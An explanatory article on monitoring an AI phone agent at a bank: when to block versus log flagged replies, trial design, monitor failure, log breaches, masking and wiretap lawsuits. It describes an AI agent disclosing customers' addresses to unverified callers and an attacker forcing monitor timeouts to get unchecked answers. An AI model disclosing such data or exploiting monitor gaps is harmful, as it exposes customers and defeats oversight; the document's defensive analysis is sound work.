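Software that intervenes to stop violations will sometimes intervene in calls that have none. A false alarm that triggered a fixed line and blocked the order would deny the real Helen Marsh her replacement card, even though she had been verified. Whether the software should intervene therefore depends on how likely the violation is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the software can still prevent.

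### When an intervention is worth its cost

Suppose the monitor flags a reply that has probability *p* of being a violation. Let *F* be the harm from a false intervention, *M* the harm from the violation, and *q* the share of *M* that intervening would still prevent.

If the software only logs the flag, the expected harm is *pM*. If it intervenes, there are two possible losses. With probability 1 − *p* there was no violation, and an innocent caller bears the cost *F*. With probability *p* the violation was real, and the part that the software could not prevent, (1 − *q*)*M*, still happens. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

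(1 − *p*)*F* + *p*(1 − *q*)*M* < *pM*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *qM*)

*F* and *M* can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. If a disclosure does 50 times as much harm as a false intervention (*F* = 1, *M* = 50), the threshold is 2 per cent when the software can prevent all the harm and 9 per cent when it can prevent only a fifth.

These thresholds look low. At the threshold, an operator accepts *qM*/*F* false interventions to stop one violation, which here is 50 when *q* is 1 and 10 when *q* is 0.2. The operator can check the thresholds by deciding whether it would accept that many. If a bank would not refuse 50 genuine customers to protect one address, it has set *F* too low or *M* too high.

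The formula also rests on several assumptions:

- *p* is a real probability. A monitor's score of 0.9 usually isn't one. If 18 of every 100 replies with that score turn out to be violations, *p* is 18 per cent.
- Intervening costs nothing extra when the violation is real. If it costs *F* every time, the threshold becomes *F*/(*qM*), which changes 9 per cent to 10 and leaves 2 per cent almost the same.
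- Logging alone prevents no harm. If staff read the log the same day and can cancel a replacement card before it is in the post, *q* should count only the harm that intervening prevents beyond that.
- One decision does not affect the next. In practice a second wrong refusal in the same call probably costs more than the first, because the customer may give up.
- The harm is the same for everyone. An address matters far more if the caller is a violent former partner, so a bank should set a higher *M* for customers who have told it that they are at risk.

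In the earlier example, the share of flags that were real fell from 18 to about 2 per cent once the bank had fixed most of its agent's faults. Under the first assumption, the same flag then no longer justifies interrupting the agent while it reads out an address when *q* is 0.2, and it only just justifies blocking an address the caller has not yet heard.

### Four cases

The costs in this table are invented, and an operator would have to choose its own.

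| What the monitor flags | Intervention | *F* | *M* | *q* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A card number about to be spoken | Substitute a refusal | 1 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| An address already half spoken | Cut off speech | 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 9% |
| A required statement that the agent can still make | Remind the agent | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| A slightly off-topic remark | Cut off speech | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |

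If a monitor gives each of four possible violations a probability of 5 per cent, the software should replace the card number and remind the agent about the statement, but only log the address and the remark. It is therefore consistent to intervene in some possible violations and only log others, even when the monitor rates them equally probable.

Logging the address makes sense at 5 per cent, because 19 of every 20 interruptions would affect a caller who is entitled to the address, and the twentieth caller has already heard most of it. The choice also depends on which part of the address the agent has said. If the caller has heard only "48", cutting the agent off might prevent 90 per cent of the harm, and the threshold is about 2 per cent. Once she has heard "Corbett", very little is left to protect. After the last word, *q* is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent, so stopping the audio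 is pointless, but the software should still hold back whatever the agent is about to say next.

For a required statement, *p* is the probability that the agent will miss the deadline. It is usually small early in the call, when the agent has not yet reached that part of the script, so the software should wait until there is just enough time left for a reminder to work. A reminder does little harm because at worst the caller hears the same notice twice.

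Off-topic remarks are the clearest case for logging rather than intervening. Few topic classifiers will reach 80 per cent confidence on a sentence that is only slightly off topic, and a supervisor can learn more from a week of such remarks than from any single one.

The software may also have several interventions to choose from. Suppose masking an address causes a loss of 0.3 when it is wrong and prevents 90 per cent of the harm from a real violation, while a full refusal causes a loss of 1 when it is wrong and prevents all of the harm. With *M* at 50, logging has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a violation is below about 0.7 per cent, masking has the lowest from there to about 12 per cent, and refusal has the lowest above that. A mild response to a doubtful flag and a firm one to a probable violation will usually work better than a single cut-off between doing nothing and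 ending the call.

### Whether to log first

An operator has reason to start in log-only mode because it doesn't know its monitor's error rates on its own calls, and no published test of a live monitor supplies them. A monitor that did well on simulated calls may flag every customer with a certain accent, and in blocking mode the operator would learn this from complaints. Log-only mode adds no delay and doesn't block any customer's request. It also shows how often the agent breaks rules when nothing stops it, which is harder to see once the monitor starts changing the conversation.

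The argument for blocking from the first day is that reviewing a log later can't undo a disclosure the caller has already heard. During a log-only trial, the bank knowingly lets through disclosures it could have stopped.

Both arguments are good, and the choice depends on the relative harm of a wrongly blocked call (*F*) and a missed disclosure (*M*). Suppose a trial of 10,000 calls includes 50 with disclosures, and the monitor catches 45 of them in time but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,950 clean calls. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 50, blocking prevents 2,250 units of harm and causes 199. Blocking would remain worthwhile until the monitor wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of clean calls. A bank can probably rule out a rate that high by running the monitor on old recordings, so it has little reason to wait before turning on blocking for serious disclosures.

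If the harm is only 5, the break-even rate falls to about 2.3 per cent. That is too close to the expected rate to guess which is higher, so a log-only trial is the better start for lesser faults such as hints, tone and topics.

Withholding the customer's record from the agent until the caller passes verification would also make the trial itself less risky.

### Running the trial

In a log-only trial, the monitor should run on live calls, in the same place and with the same delays as it will later. For each flag, it records the rule, the score, the session state, the time of the verdict, the playback position, and the action the software would have taken. The playback position matters because a correct verdict that arrives two seconds late has a much lower *q* than the operator may have assumed.

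Staff then label each flag as real or false, and the operator compares the share that are real with the threshold for that rule. The threshold for the half-spoken address is 9 per cent. If 20 of 100 flags are real violations, the true share is probably between 13 and 29 per cent, which is above the threshold. If only 3 of 30 are real, the result is inconclusive because the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. When violations are rare, the operator may need to run a long trial or plant some violations.

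When the monitor only logs, the first flag in each call is the only fair guide to what blocking would do. If the agent discloses an address and then discusses it for a minute, the monitor may raise six flags, but the last five would not have occurred if the software had blocked the first disclosure.

A log-only trial can't show how callers react to an interruption, or whether the command to clear queued audio works on the bank's phone line. The operator can learn those things only by turning blocking on, which is a reason to do it in stages.

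A sensible first stage turns on blocking only for the rules with the lowest thresholds and the firmest evidence, such as tool calls before verification and exact matches on card numbers, and keeps the other rules in log-only mode. The operator can enable blocking on, say, a random 5 per cent of calls and compare hang-ups and repeat calls with the other 95 per cent. In 100,000 calls, a monitor that wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean calls would interrupt about 100 of them at this stage, compared with about 2,000 if blocking applied to every call. The operator should decide beforehand what result would send a rule back to logging, because bad results are easy to explain away after the launch.

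If calls are selected at random, a thief who is refused once can ring again and will probably be among the 95 per cent. Selecting by customer account avoids this, as does quickly extending intervention to all calls for the most harmful disclosures.

### If the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to reply. The software then has to either let the call continue unchecked (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). Some products make this choice without the operator noticing, as LiteLLM does when a developer selects an unsupported filter.

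The threshold formula works here too, with *p* as the probability of a violation when there is no monitor to flag it. Suppose the harm from ending a call is 5, because the customer gets no help. With *M* at 50 and *q* at 1, the bank should end the call only if the risk is above 9 per cent. On an ordinary call the risk is about 0.5 per cent, so the call should continue. For a caller who has failed verification and is asking why, it may be as high as 60 per cent, and the agent should not keep talking freely.

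As a middle option, the software can restrict the agent by removing its access to customer records and refusing account changes, while still letting it answer general questions or pass the call to a person. The agent may still disclose what it has already read, so after an account lookup the software may have to switch to prewritten lines. Simple checks in ordinary code, such as matching the agent's words against the record, can run on the bank's own server and keep working when a remote language model fails.

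The software must detect a monitoring failure before it can respond to it. Each check therefore needs a time limit, and the log must distinguish "no violation found" from "no verdict". If the monitor restarts during a call and loses the session state, the software should treat the caller as unverified until it has restored the record or checked their identity again.

Failing open also lets an attacker get unchecked answers by making the check time out, for example with a very long question. A timeout after failed verification should therefore count as a failed check.

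### The log as a target

A log-only monitor still creates a risk because its log collects the personal data it was meant to protect. A breach of the log can expose everyone who has ever called, far more people than when an agent discloses one customer's address to one caller.

CreditNirvana, an Indian company whose AI agents telephone borrowers about overdue loans, left about 315,000 call recordings exposed. WIRED broke the story on 18 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una plataforma india de cobro de deudas con IA dejó expuestos datos* (2026). Eaton Zveare, an independent researcher, had found an access key in the code of the call centre's web page. Every visitor's browser downloads that code, so anyone could take the key and skip the login. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) adds that the company had transcribed and analysed the calls, and that the same key gave access to the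 system's suggested next step for each borrower.

A second flaw, in the company's main platform, exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with identity documents and full credit reports. Zveare reported both flaws through India's computer emergency response team on 30 May, and CreditNirvana fixed them on 2 June. There is no public sign that anyone else used them, though someone may have.

Monitoring those calls would not have helped, because the data could be exposed without the agents saying anything improper. It could even have made the exposure worse by adding searchable transcripts with the sensitive moments marked. Infobae reports that the key also let its holder manage the AI agents and launch calling campaigns. If a monitor's dashboard displays the log and controls the rules, a thief who gets in can read past disclosures and turn off the protection against new ones.

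Other archives have leaked through equally basic errors. A researcher writing for ExpressVPN found three databases with no password that held 3.7 million chat logs, call recordings and transcripts from 2024 to 2026. All the files in the sample the researcher reviewed referred to Sears Home Services, and the databases included customers' names and home addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 10m Conversations Exposed in AI Call Center Hack* describes an older case in which attackers did take the data, collecting more than 10.2 million conversations through the management dashboard of an AI call-centre platform in the Middle East.

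### Masking, retention and access

The safest way to handle personal data in a log is not to store it. To judge a flagged address disclosure, for example, a reviewer needs to know that the agent spoke an address, that it came from the customer's record, and that the caller had failed verification. The reviewer rarely needs the address itself, so separate placeholders, such as "record address" and "caller's address", are usually enough.

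Scrambling the value with a standard hash function is a poor substitute. The last four digits of a card have only 10,000 possible values, so a thief can hash them all in a moment and see which one matches. Random labels don't have this problem if the software deletes the link between each label and its value after the call.

LiveKit publishes code that masks a transcript at the end of a call, before saving it. The code uses the same four patterns as the company's example for live speech, so it would remove most card numbers but leave an address such as "48 Corbett Street" in full. It also masks only the part of each entry labelled "content", so if the application stores tool results under another label, the customer's record is archived unmasked. An operator should test the exported file as well as the masking function, and should also mask the audio, because it contains the same personal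 data.

The longer a company keeps call recordings, the more of them a thief can take at once. CreditNirvana's main platform listed 214,000 calls by its voice bot in May 2026. At that rate, a company that recorded every call and kept the recordings for a year would hold more than 2.5 million.

An operator needs to keep the flagged calls to check for false alarms, but only a random sample of the others to check for violations the monitor missed. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 2,440 of 100,000 calls. If the bank keeps those and a random 1,000 others, it can delete more than 96 per cent of its recordings. Complaints and legal duties may require it to keep some calls longer, and those can go into a separate store that the review team does not use.

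To control access to recordings, the server has to check each request against the permissions of the person asking. In the CreditNirvana case, the call centre had a login page, but the server never used the proof of login. Reviewers should see masked transcripts by default and give a reason for opening the audio, and the software should record each time they open it. People who can read the log should not automatically be able to change the agent or the monitor.

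### Wiretap claims and California's risk assessments

Masking and access controls protect the data from outsiders, but callers may also object to the monitor's supplier hearing the call. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires consent from everyone on a call before anyone records it, and has a separate section on intercepting a conversation in transit. Parties in recent lawsuits dispute whether an AI vendor is the company's tool, like a tape recorder, or a third party listening in. According to Mondaq's *ORDER GONE WRONG*, some courts have tested this by asking whether the vendor can use the data for its own purposes.

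The case most relevant to voice agents is *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in a California state court on 30 July 2026. The plaintiff says she rang a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent, which took her name and card number and transcribed the call. According to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), she heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but argues that the notice did not disclose that an AI company would receive her words and use them to improve its models. As of that article's date, 22 October, the court had not ruled on these allegations.

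A federal court in California accepted a similar argument at an early stage of a case against Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. On 13 August 2026 the court let wiretap claims proceed, though Otter may still win the case. According to National Law Review's *INVITED PARTICIPANT OR THIRD-PARTY EAVESDROPPER?*, the deciding point was that Otter allegedly kept the recordings to train its own models.

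Google did better on 22 October, in a case about its software for customer-service calls. The court sent three plaintiffs, who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover, to private arbitration and paused their claims. The order did not decide whether Google broke the law, but National Law Review's *GOOGLE ARBITRATION VICTORY IN CIPA LITIGATION* notes that the court treated lack of consent as part of what the plaintiffs must prove, which helps defendants. The judge also dismissed claims over calls to Home Depot, Eslinger (2026) reported the next day in *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls*.

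In Illinois, a patient sued Heartland Dental and its phone supplier, RingCentral, over software that transcribed patients' calls as they happened. A federal court dismissed the case on 13 January 2026 because it considered the software part of RingCentral's ordinary business. The patient filed again on 3 February, now claiming that the AI tools are an optional extra and that RingCentral trains its models on the calls. *When AI Answers The Phone* (Thomas, 2026) reported in March that the case was continuing.

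None of these suits concerns a monitor that checks an AI agent for disclosures, but an outside company that runs one could face the same question. Switching from blocking to logging would not avoid it, because the monitor reads the call either way. Running the monitor on the operator's own servers would probably help more, or a contract that forbids the outside company to keep calls or train on them. The opening notice can also tell callers that an outside AI company processes the call.

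California's Consumer Privacy Act has a separate requirement for risk assessments. According to an article on Mondaq, recording calls may trigger one if the recordings contain sensitive personal information, such as social security numbers or voiceprints used to identify people, or if analysis of the calls is used to make significant decisions about customers, such as whether to lend to them. A monitor that only checks what an AI agent says is less likely to meet the second condition, but a bank could meet it by reusing the monitor's transcripts to score borrowers. The Act excludes some medical data that other laws cover, so a clinic's position may differ from a bank's.

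Consent to recording and risk assessment are separate requirements. For both, the operator needs to know what it records, where and for how long it stores the recordings, who can open them, and which AI tools process them.
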